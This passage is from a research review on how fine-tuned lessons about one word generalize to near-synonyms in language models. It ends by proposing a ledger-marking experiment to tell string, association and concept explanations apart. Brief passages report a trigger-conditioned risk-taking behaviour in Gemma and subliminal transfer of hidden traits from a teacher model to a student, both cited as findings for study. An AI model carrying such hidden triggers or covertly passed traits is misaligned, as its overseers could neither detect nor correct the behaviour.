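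If that direction causes the effect of training, adding it to the original model should have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tested this on the function task by adding the average of the vectors. It worked in the early layers, though less reliably than LoRA. They also trained a single vector from scratch for each task, which did at least as well as LoRA on all but the trigger task.

To see what a vector meant, Wang and colleagues looked for the tokens whose output vectors it most resembled. For the model trained to choose safe options, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "less" or "reduce" in Chinese and Kannada, along with "clarinet". Most of these words are related in meaning but not in spelling, which is hard to explain if training had changed only one string. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represented the general concept and used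 it for many purposes, and that training found this existing representation.

A constant vector would also explain why a lesson can spread very widely. Suppose training adds the vector v, with strength c, to the representation h of every token:

h_new = h + cv

For a small change, the model's score for "yes" on a question x rises by about

Δf(x) ≈ c ∇f(x) · v

where the gradient ∇f(x) is now taken with respect to h instead of the weights. Neither v nor c depends on whether the question mentions a cafe. The score for a restaurant rises as much as the score for a cafe if the later layers respond to v in the same way, and so does the score for a garage.

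This would make relative transfer almost meaningless. For example, if rule-following rose from 10% to 90% for cafes, 88% for restaurants and 85% for garages, R would be 3/5, or 0.6, even though the model had learned almost nothing specific to cafes.

However, a constant vector can have different effects on different inputs, because later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. In the trigger task, adding one vector at the last token made Gemma take risks only when the trigger was present. The vector did this by changing the attention queries, and when the researchers restored the original queries, the trigger stopped working. A vector learned from cafes might affect restaurants more than garages if later layers respond to it mainly when a business serves food.

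The explanation also has a limit in the trigger task, where the model behaved correctly on new examples of the training task but did worse than the original model when asked about the trigger. LoRA failed too, so the failure doesn't show that a vector is too simple. The vectors for locations and functions didn't resemble any recognizable words. For the functions, training again from a different random start gave a rather different vector, and none of these vectors looked much like the difference between the real function's representation and the codename's. "Pointing towards a concept" therefore describes the risk task better than the others.

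A more specific problem for the cafe case is that when the researchers trained vectors directly for locations and functions, they added them only at the codename's tokens. The vector at "City 12345" could represent everything the model knows about Tokyo, but the researchers chose the exact string that would activate it. These results show that the content of a lesson can be general, but not that the lesson would carry over to another name for the city.

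Other kinds of narrow training also leave a constant trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text. An AI agent given these differences and five chances to question the models identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences identified it in only 39%, even with 50 chances. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the differences pointed to words such as "culinary".

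The researchers then restored the original activations along this one direction in three small models trained on false facts. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Minder and colleagues interpret the trace as a form of overfitting. If every document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always predicting text about baking. Adding ordinary text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the trace, but one model also learned the false facts less well. A company that trains only on Ashby's cafes might therefore get a model that brings up cafes and ratings too often, and mixing in other text should help.

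### A preference stored as the start of a name

A constant push can also favor a particular token, as Kim and Choi (2026) found in *A balloon effect*, a study of subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another's outputs even though those outputs never mention the trait. For example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

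Kim and Choi used small versions of Qwen and Llama as teachers and gave them a favorite animal or an emotion. They stated the preference in the prompt for some teachers and fine-tuned others on 200 short answers, such as "My favorite animal is the raven", mixed with 400 ordinary answers.

The fine-tuned animal teachers had stored something very close to a string. When they wrote numbers, the one token of about 150,000 that training had promoted most was usually the first token of the animal's name, such as "ch" for the chub, a freshwater fish, and that first token never ranked below fourth. "Fish", the closest neighbor in meaning according to the prompted teacher, ranked 2,588th. That is still in the top 2%, so meaning may have had an effect, but it was tiny compared with that of the name's first token.

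The researchers also prevented the teachers from writing digits or the animal's name. A Qwen teacher trained to prefer quolls then wrote "quinoa", "quell" and "queso" more often, and the warbler teacher wrote words related to war. When the researchers also banned the first piece of the name, they could no longer detect the preference. This resembles a rule about "cafe" that extends to "cafeteria" but not to "restaurant".

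The prompted teachers behaved much more as if they had a concept. Across 28 animals, teachers told to love a larger or faster animal tended to write higher numbers, with correlations of 0.50 for body weight (on a log scale) and 0.49 for top speed. When the researchers held the model's internal directions for size and speed at neutral values, the differences between animals fell by about half. Doing the same with random directions didn't change them. So the same preference could involve facts about the animal when it came from a prompt, but mostly a piece of the animal's name when it came from this kind of fine-tuning.

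### Why training can favor a token

The training loss helps explain the difference. In the animal data, the only tokens that differ from one animal to another are those of the name. For the first piece of "chub", a training step moves the final representation h in the direction

u_ch − Σ_v p_v u_v

where u_v is the output vector of token v and p_v is its current probability. The first term points towards "ch", and the second subtracts the average of all the tokens the model considered likely. "Fish" benefits only if its output vector resembles that of "ch", and the loss gives no credit for knowing what a chub is.

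Kim and Choi's measurements fit this account. The gradient had a cosine of 0.77 to 0.85 with the output vector of the name's first piece. The alignment was strong in Qwen's last layers but almost absent around the middle of the model. Most of the push was the same at every position, so the fine-tuned models became more likely to produce the name even after "The capital of France is", where its log-probability rose by 2.7, making it about 15 times as likely. Whether the training sentences expressed liking or dislike made little difference, which resembles the trouble with negation in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

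In the risk task, the safe option differed between questions, so promoting a single token could not reduce the loss on every example, whereas a general tendency towards caution could. This probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies, but they also trained different parts of the model. In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues changed a single layer well before the output, which leaves less opportunity to promote one token directly. Kim and Choi changed all the weights, including those of the last layers, where a preference for one token is easiest to store.

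Neither result transfers directly to cafes. If the company trains on questions about Ashby, "cafe" appears in the question, but the loss usually applies only to the answer, "yes". The easiest thing for the model to learn may then be to say "yes" more often, whatever the business. If the company trains on full statements instead, like "Cafes in Ashby must post their ratings", the loss also applies to the tokens of "cafe", and the model may become more likely to write that word. Kim and Choi measured which words a model produces, not how it processes the taught word in a question, so their study doesn't show that a model would treat "cafe" there as just a string.

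A model can also learn a lesson as a general direction without showing it in its answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) added a vector to a teacher's activations and trained a student on the teacher's outputs. The student always learned the vector, but it adopted the trait to very different degrees. The trait transferred more strongly when adding the vector directly to a model was also effective.

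### New words and the synonyms a model gives for them

Neologism learning, by contrast, teaches a model a new word for a concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added invented words to Gemma 3 4B and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word in the model's input. The training prompts ended with a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", followed by an answer that was, for example, one sentence long or full of flattery.

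Across seven concepts, using the new word closed on average 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of each new word and replaced the word in the prompt with these. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one 39%. A longer description, compiled by another model from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%.

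| Concept taught | Synonym from the model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | Statement | 86% |
| One-sentence answers | Record | 0% |
| Short answers | Precise | 48% |
| Long answers | Detailed | −6% |
| Flattery | Unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | Tiny | 24% |

Some of these words have the intended effect on the model, but a person wouldn't see them as synonyms. The researchers call them machine-only synonyms. Their main example is "lack", which Gemma gave as a synonym for a new word meaning a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

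The lists of synonyms may partly reflect how the training began. Each new word started as a copy of an ordinary one, either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and those for the word meaning frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These look more like synonyms of the starting word than of the concept. "Precise" may also shorten answers because people who ask for precision often want brevity.

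None of this is transfer, because the rest of the model stayed fixed during training, so "lack" must already have had its effect. Hewitt and colleagues show that a model can relate a newly learned word to words it already has, and that the words it treats as synonyms can differ from a dictionary's. An experimenter who picks test words only from WordNet could therefore miss some of the words to which a rule about cafes spreads. A new word is useful to a company that wants to keep a rule from spreading, because training the new word can't change answers to prompts that don't contain it.

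### Readable information and used information

Suppose a probe can tell from a fine-tuned model's representation of "restaurant" that restaurants serve food. It is tempting to conclude that the model applied the cafe rule for that reason, but a small example shows why this doesn't follow. Let a model represent each place by two numbers, the first of which is 1 if the place serves food and the second 1 if it is a business. Its score for "yes" is

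f = 0 × (serves food) + 4 × (business) − 2

A probe can read the first number perfectly, but changing that number does not affect the model's answers, and the model applies the rule to cafes, restaurants and garages alike.

A probe can also succeed by memorizing which words belong in which group. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too. To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the direction the probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

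Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, applied both kinds of test to categories. They searched four open models for directions that represent what a thing belongs to, such as France for Paris. They first used the directions to identify the right category from a representation. Then they tried to change the model's answer, for instance by subtracting the direction for France from the representation of "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. The table gives the success rates for two of the models.

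| Subject | Llama 3.2 3B: read | Llama 3.2 3B: changed | Qwen3 14B: read | Qwen3 14B: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could identify an organism's category 80% of the time but change the model's answer only 12% of the time. The model may still use the category in a way that this intervention doesn't affect, so a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The successes are quite convincing, because in Llama 3.1 8B the intervention worked 56% of the time, while random directions of the same size worked only 0.1% of the time.

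Some changes also carried over to broader categories. In one case, the researchers changed the location of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model then favored Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. When all three levels should have changed for a place, the direct parent changed in 30% of cases, the next level in 56% and the top level in 63%. The broader answers often changed when the narrower one didn't, so the model can't always have inferred the broader answers from the narrower one. Still, this is better evidence of a usable category than a probe alone can give.

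The gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses to answer also appears outside categories. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions wrongly and studied a probe for truth in the model. They ranked the model's features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing up to 54 of these shared features changed as many as 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for matching the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

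A model can contain the right information even when its answer is wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in a model that counts objects in pictures, some middle-layer representations affected the count although a probe could barely read it from them. A probe's failure to find a category therefore does not prove that the category plays no part.

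This limits what the earlier results can show about cafes. Mehri and Schütze's probe results were only correlational, and Rodriguez and colleagues used swaps to test whether a model relies on such information, but only for rules stated in the prompt. Both before and after the cafe lesson, a probe could probably find in the model the information that restaurants serve food. To show that the lesson relies on this information, an experimenter would have to change it in the fine-tuned model and see whether the model stopped applying the rule to restaurants.

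## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

No published study seems to have taught a language model different rules about the same category word and compared how far each rule extends to a near-synonym. The experiment proposed here, which nobody has run, would test whether transfer from "cafe" to "restaurant" depends on what the rule is about.

### Marks in a ledger

The lessons come from an invented novel in which the officials of Ashby keep ledgers, and every entry has a violet, green, amber or white mark. The experimenters train one copy of the model on the sentence "In the town ledger, the entry for cafes has a violet mark." The color is arbitrary, so the model can't predict it before training. Anything can have an entry in a ledger, so the experimenters can sensibly ask about a restaurant, a waiter or even a cape.

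Two more copies learn the same sentence, except that the mark is in "the kitchen inspector's ledger" for one and "the queue inspector's ledger" for the other. Cafes and restaurants both have kitchens, but in many cafes people queue at a counter to order, while in most restaurants a waiter comes to the table. The lessons don't explain what either inspector looks for, so the model has to infer it from "kitchen" or "queue". That word comes before "cafes" so that it can affect how the model represents "cafes".

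The procedure for each copy is as follows:

1. Ask the original model for the color of every test word. It should choose violet about a quarter of the time, and no more often for restaurants than for warehouses. If it has a preference, change the colors or the wording.
2. Teach the rule in four wordings, along with marks of the other three colors for chapels, stables and windmills. These have neither a public kitchen nor a queue, and they stop the model from learning to answer "violet" to everything.
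3. Ask about the test words in a fifth wording.
4. Repeat with new random colors and a new random order of the training examples, at least five times.

Much of this experiment follows Mehri and Schütze, who also calculated the training loss only on the new label. This means the model is not trained to write the word "cafe". Their main result barely changed with new random labels, but it combines 70 relations, and the result for a single pair of words could vary much more.

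The experimenters should also state the same lessons in a prompt, without training, and insert the sentence about cafes by editing the model's weights. The best explanation may differ between training, prompting and weight editing.

### The test words

| Test word | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Restaurant | The near-synonym, which has a kitchen but usually no queue to order |
| Bistro | Another near-synonym, but a less common word |
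| Post office | Has a queue but no kitchen |
| Coffee, waiter | Associates of "cafe" that aren't places |
| Cape | Differs from "cafe" by one letter |
| Cafendo | An invented word that starts with the same token as "cafe" |
| Kahvila | Finnish for "cafe" |
| "A small place that sells hot drinks and snacks" | Describes a cafe without using a category word |
| Warehouse | The unrelated control word, with neither a public kitchen nor a queue |

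"Cafendo" is a better test of the string explanation than "cape", which looks like "cafe" to a person but may share no tokens with it. The experimenters would have to check how each model's tokenizer splits "cafendo" and invent a different word if it shares no tokens with "cafe" either.

Riess (1940) used similar sets of words in *Semantic Conditioning Involving the Galvanic Skin Reflex*. Riess repeatedly showed students a word together with a loud buzzer until the word alone changed the electrical resistance of their skin. After training students on "surf", for example, Riess tested the near-synonym "wave" and the sound-alike "serf". Across four sets of words, the response grew by an average of 346% for the taught words, 141% for near-synonyms and 94.5% for sound-alikes.

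These results suggest that meaning mattered more than sound, but only four to nine students saw each set, and Riess reported no results for an unrelated word. After many loud buzzers, the students may have reacted more strongly to any word. Relative transfer to the near-synonyms was (141 − 94.5)/(346 − 94.5), or 0.18, if that explains all of the increased reaction to the sound-alikes, and 141/346, or 0.41, if it explains none. The experiment includes the warehouse to remove this uncertainty.

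Luria and Vinogradova (1959), in *An Objective Investigation of the Dynamics of Semantic Systems*, tested a wider range of words on seven adults, who received a painful electric shock after the Russian word for "violin". The words for "mandolin", "bow" and "string" soon produced the same reaction in their blood vessels as "violin". "Drum" and "concert" produced a milder reaction. In some cases, so did "skrepka" (paper clip), which sounds like "skripka" (violin). "Cupboard" produced no reaction.

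Mandolins belong to the same category as violins, while bows are only associated with them, yet both words produced the full reaction. This doesn't show that people lack a category of instruments. A shock isn't a fact about instruments, so it gives no reason to include mandolins but leave out bows. The mark in the town ledger has the same weakness. It can measure how far a lesson spreads when nothing indicates which similarities matter, but the other two ledgers are needed to show whether the spread follows the subject of the rule.

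### One word, two rules

The central test compares the kitchen ledger with the queue ledger. If a model extends a rule based on the specific feature the words share, it should apply the kitchen mark to restaurants more than the queue mark, and apply the queue mark to post offices instead. If the model extends every rule to whatever is most like a cafe overall, it should apply both marks equally to restaurants and hardly at all to post offices.

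Heit and Rubinstein found the first pattern in people when they compared facts about anatomy with facts about behavior. Rodriguez and colleagues couldn't test language models for this pattern with "is daxable", and they suggest using their methods with properties of a recognizable kind. For example, a model might extend a fact about a new artery from bears to whales, since both are mammals, but a fact about a way of hunting from tigers to eagles. Padmanabhan and colleagues made half of their invented properties sound real, such as "is made of bergentium", but they didn't compare different kinds of similarity.

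The table shows how much relative transfer each explanation predicts.

| Test word | String: either ledger | Association: either ledger | Concept: kitchen ledger | Concept: queue ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, bistro | None | High | High | Low |
| Post office | None | Low | Low | High |
| Coffee, waiter | None | Medium to high | Low | Low |
| Cape | Little or none | Low | Low | Low |
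| Cafendo | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Kahvila | None | High | High | High |
| Description of a cafe | None | Medium to high | High | High |

If a model extends neither mark to restaurants, it may have tied the rule to the string "cafe" or to a narrow category of cafes. The Finnish word "kahvila" and the description can tell these apart, because a narrow category should still include the places they refer to. In the queue ledger, if the model applies the mark to "kahvila" but not to "restaurant", it must be able to extend that rule to other words.

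"Low" in the table may still be above zero. In another experiment, Heit and Rubinstein had people rate how similar pairs of animals were in anatomy and in behavior. Only anatomical similarity affected conclusions about anatomy, but both kinds affected conclusions about behavior. People may likewise extend the queue mark to restaurants to some degree, because the two places are alike in other ways.

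The experimenters therefore need human answers to the same questions. Han and colleagues know of no psychological model that predicts in general how the property changes people's inferences, so a formula can't replace those answers. The experimenters should also ask people whether each place has a kitchen and whether customers queue there. Many cafes have table service and many restaurants have queues, so cafes and restaurants might differ less than they seem to.

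### The other direction and other words

Another set of copies should learn the mark for restaurants and answer questions about cafes. In the kitchen ledger, both association and concept again predict high transfer. The queue ledger is harder to interpret because the prediction depends on how the model relates the two words. If it treats a cafe as a kind of restaurant, as WordNet does, the mark should extend to cafes even though people order differently there, but if it treats them as sister categories, the mark should apply only to restaurants. The two-rule test is therefore clearer when the taught word is "cafe", though the reverse direction may show which relation the model uses. For a fair comparison, both sets of copies should reach the same score on their taught word before testing.

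Even a perfect result for "cafe" and "restaurant" could be due to a quirk of those two words, so the experiment needs other pairs of near-synonyms. Each pair needs a third word that has the feature on which the two differ but not the features they share. For example, hostels and hotels both have beds, but hostels often have shared showers, as gyms do. Ferries and boats both have hulls, but many ferries carry cars, as car transporters do. A few pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" would serve as a check, because almost any rule about one should apply to the other.

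The analysis should treat each pair as one observation, because even thousands of questions about cafes give evidence about only one pair. Suppose the difference in relative transfer between the two ledgers has a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure) across pairs. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.4/√50, or about 0.06. The 95% interval would then be roughly ±0.11, which is narrow enough to detect a moderate difference.

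With fifty pairs, two directions, three ledgers and five repetitions, the experiment requires 1,500 fine-tuning runs per model. That is about twice as many as Mehri and Schütze ran across all their models, though each run here involves fewer facts. It would be worth testing several model sizes, because Sobotka and colleagues found less generalization in larger models trained on the same invented facts. The version with the rule in the prompt can be run on the leading closed models, but the internal test requires access to a model's activations.

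### A sample analysis with invented numbers

Suppose the original model chooses violet 25% of the time for every word. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Violet after kitchen lesson | Relative transfer, kitchen | Violet after queue lesson | Relative transfer, queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe | 95% | 1.00 | 95% | 1.00 |
| Restaurant | 69% | 0.60 | 43% | 0.20 |
| Post office | 37% | 0.11 | 56% | 0.40 |
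| Warehouse | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |

Relative transfer to restaurants is 0.40 higher after the kitchen lesson than after the queue lesson. For post offices, it is 0.29 lower.

If only the restaurant figure fell, the queue rule might be spreading less to every word, but that wouldn't explain why the post office figure rises. If both differences also appeared in the other pairs, they would be strong evidence against an association that ignores the rule.

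A model could also score 0.60 and 0.50 for restaurants and 0.11 and 0.15 for post offices. If the differences were reliable across pairs, the model would be extending rules mostly by overall similarity, with a small adjustment for the subject. Both explanations would then be partly right, and reporting the size of each effect would be more informative than choosing one explanation.

### Testing the shared component

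To find out what inside the model causes selective transfer, the experimenters could first look for a direction in its representations, before the lesson, that separates places with kitchens from places without. They should fit this direction using examples such as pubs and banks, and none of the words in the experiment. They would then find another direction for places where people queue.

After the lesson, they would remove the kitchen direction from the representation of "restaurant" and ask for the color again:

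h_new = h − (h · d) d

Here h is the representation and d has length 1, so h · d is the amount of h that lies along d. If the model relies on this component, removing it should make the model extend the kitchen mark to restaurants less often. Removing it should affect the queue mark less, while removing the queue direction should make the model extend the queue mark to post offices less often. As a further check, an interchange intervention could copy the kitchen component from "restaurant" into "warehouse", which should make the model extend the kitchen mark to warehouses.

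The experimenters also need to show that other changes to the representation don't have the same effect. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) describes such a control for 472 combinations of concept and model. Removing the direction for a concept reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average. Removing a random direction had only the tiny effect expected by chance. This measured only whether the representations still contained the concept, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers depended on it.

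A random direction is also a weak control, because removing it changes almost nothing. In a list of 4,000 numbers, it accounts on average for only 1/4,000 of the squared length. To match the size of the change made by removing d, the experimenters could subtract (h · d) r, where r is a random direction of length 1. A stronger control would be a change of the same size along a direction that the model probably uses for something else, such as the difference between indoor and outdoor places.

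The model might have several ways to reach the same answer, so removing one component after training could have little effect even if the model relied on it while learning. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that changes how a model generalizes by removing chosen directions during fine-tuning, without changing the training data. If a model trained without the kitchen direction learned the mark for cafes just as well but no longer extended it to restaurants, that would be good evidence that the transfer depended on that direction.

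### Confounds

**A general bias towards violet.** Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that linked joy with the color vermilion, the model said that polluted water, sand and human skin could be vermilion. The effect was much weaker for questions that weren't about colors. A question about warehouses will therefore miss most of the bias unless it also asks for a color.

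The same study found that a text affected other answers more when its key word was surprising, and had little effect if the model had already given the word a probability above about 0.1%. In the two-rule test, if "violet" is less expected after "queue inspector" than after "kitchen inspector", the queue lesson may spread further for that reason alone. The experimenters should match these probabilities before training, and rotating the colors should even out any remaining differences. Sun and colleagues also reduced the unwanted effect by 50–95% with two techniques that still let the models learn the text, which could help if the model answers "violet" too often for warehouses.

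A model may learn to answer "violet" from the wording of the rest of the question and pay little attention to the word "cafe". Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word*, found something similar when they trained the model RoBERTa to recognize metaphorical verbs, as in "the committee absorbed the cost". They excluded all examples of 30 verbs from training. The model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.82 on verbs it had trained on and 0.67 on the excluded ones, where guessing would give about 0.50. It did about as well on the excluded verbs when it could see only the rest of the sentence, so its success on them came mainly from context.

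The context in a ledger question is nearly the same for every word, so the experimenters should also ask about an invented word with no stated meaning, such as "dorvels". If the model answers "violet" for dorvels as often as for restaurants, it hasn't used what it knows about restaurants.

A model may extend a rule less to "bistro" than to "restaurant" because "bistro" appeared less often in its training text. Mehri and Schütze counted how often their test words appeared in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Experimenters could use such counts to choose words of similar frequency or adjust for the difference. Comparing the two ledgers also helps, because "restaurant" is equally common in both.

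If the fine-tuned model can reason in writing before it answers, it might write "Cafes have a violet mark in the kitchen ledger, and restaurants have kitchens too", then answer "violet". The model would be using the shared feature in its written reasoning, which would not show that the feature affected how fine-tuning changed the weights. The main score should therefore come from the first token of an immediate answer. A second test could allow reasoning, with the results reported separately.

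**Counterexamples and the amount of training.** If the training text gave restaurants a green mark, a low score for restaurants would show only that the model had learned the exception. Chapels, stables and windmills are safer contrasts, and both ledgers have to use the same ones.

Testing someone on a related word can teach them that the rule doesn't apply to it. In Luria and Vinogradova's experiment, the reaction gradually narrowed until only "violin" produced it. More training may have made people more selective, but they had also heard "bow" and "string" repeatedly without a shock. Following "guitar" or "mandolin" with a shock brought back the reaction to the whole group of words, but following "cow" with one did not. A model's weights don't change during testing, so starting a new conversation for each question avoids this problem.

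The experimenters should test the models at several points in training. Transfer might narrow as it did in people, or the score for "restaurant" might catch up with the score for "cafe". They should compare the kitchen and queue lessons at points where the score for "cafe" has risen by the same amount, so that an effect of the amount of training isn't mistaken for selectivity.

### If a concept is only structured association

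A skeptic could say that a model that passes the two-rule test has still learned only associations, though more complicated ones. "Restaurant" often appears near "kitchen", and "post office" near "queue", so the model may have learned to answer "violet" for any word that often appears near the ledger's name. Even a small neural network with no built-in categories can learn to extend a new part from maples only to other trees, but a new behavior to all plants, because the properties it has already learned follow those patterns.

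The simpler version of this objection is testable. A cookware shop is closely associated with kitchens but doesn't prepare food for customers. If the kitchen mark reaches cookware shops as readily as restaurants, the model is probably following the topic. A stricter test would define the invented word in the prompt, using one of two sentences:

- A dorvel has a kitchen but no queue.
- A dorvel has a queue but no kitchen.

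"Dorvel" has not previously appeared near other words, and the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. If the fine-tuned model uses the relevant feature, it should extend the kitchen mark to dorvels more often after the first sentence and the queue mark more often after the second. If it relies only on which words appear together, the results should be the same after either sentence.

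An association that takes account of word order and grammar could still produce that difference. At some point, the skeptic's "structured association" and the other side's "concept" may describe the same mechanism. Psychologists who study animals have had a similar dispute. In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, Buckner (2011) explains that they usually accept that an animal has used a concept only after ruling out association, but some recent models of animal behavior meet the criteria for both. Buckner argues that neither the form of a model nor a test of behavior can settle such cases alone, so researchers should use each to improve the other. This is a good reason to run the internal test alongside the questions about colors.

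Buckner also discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's suggestion for comparing a "higher" mechanism with a "lower" one. The higher mechanism must make possible everything the lower one does, and more. If an animal never shows the extra ability when it has a fair chance to, that counts against the higher mechanism. The extra abilities here are extending the two marks in different ways and using a feature of a place the model has only just read about. If a model learned the mark for cafes well but failed both tests, that would be evidence against the concept explanation, even if its representations were neatly arranged into categories.

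If the model passed, the skeptic could still call the result "association", but could no longer claim that a rule spreads to similar words regardless of what the rule is about. The experiment couldn't settle whether the model has concepts in the sense people do, partly because human concepts may themselves be a kind of structured association.
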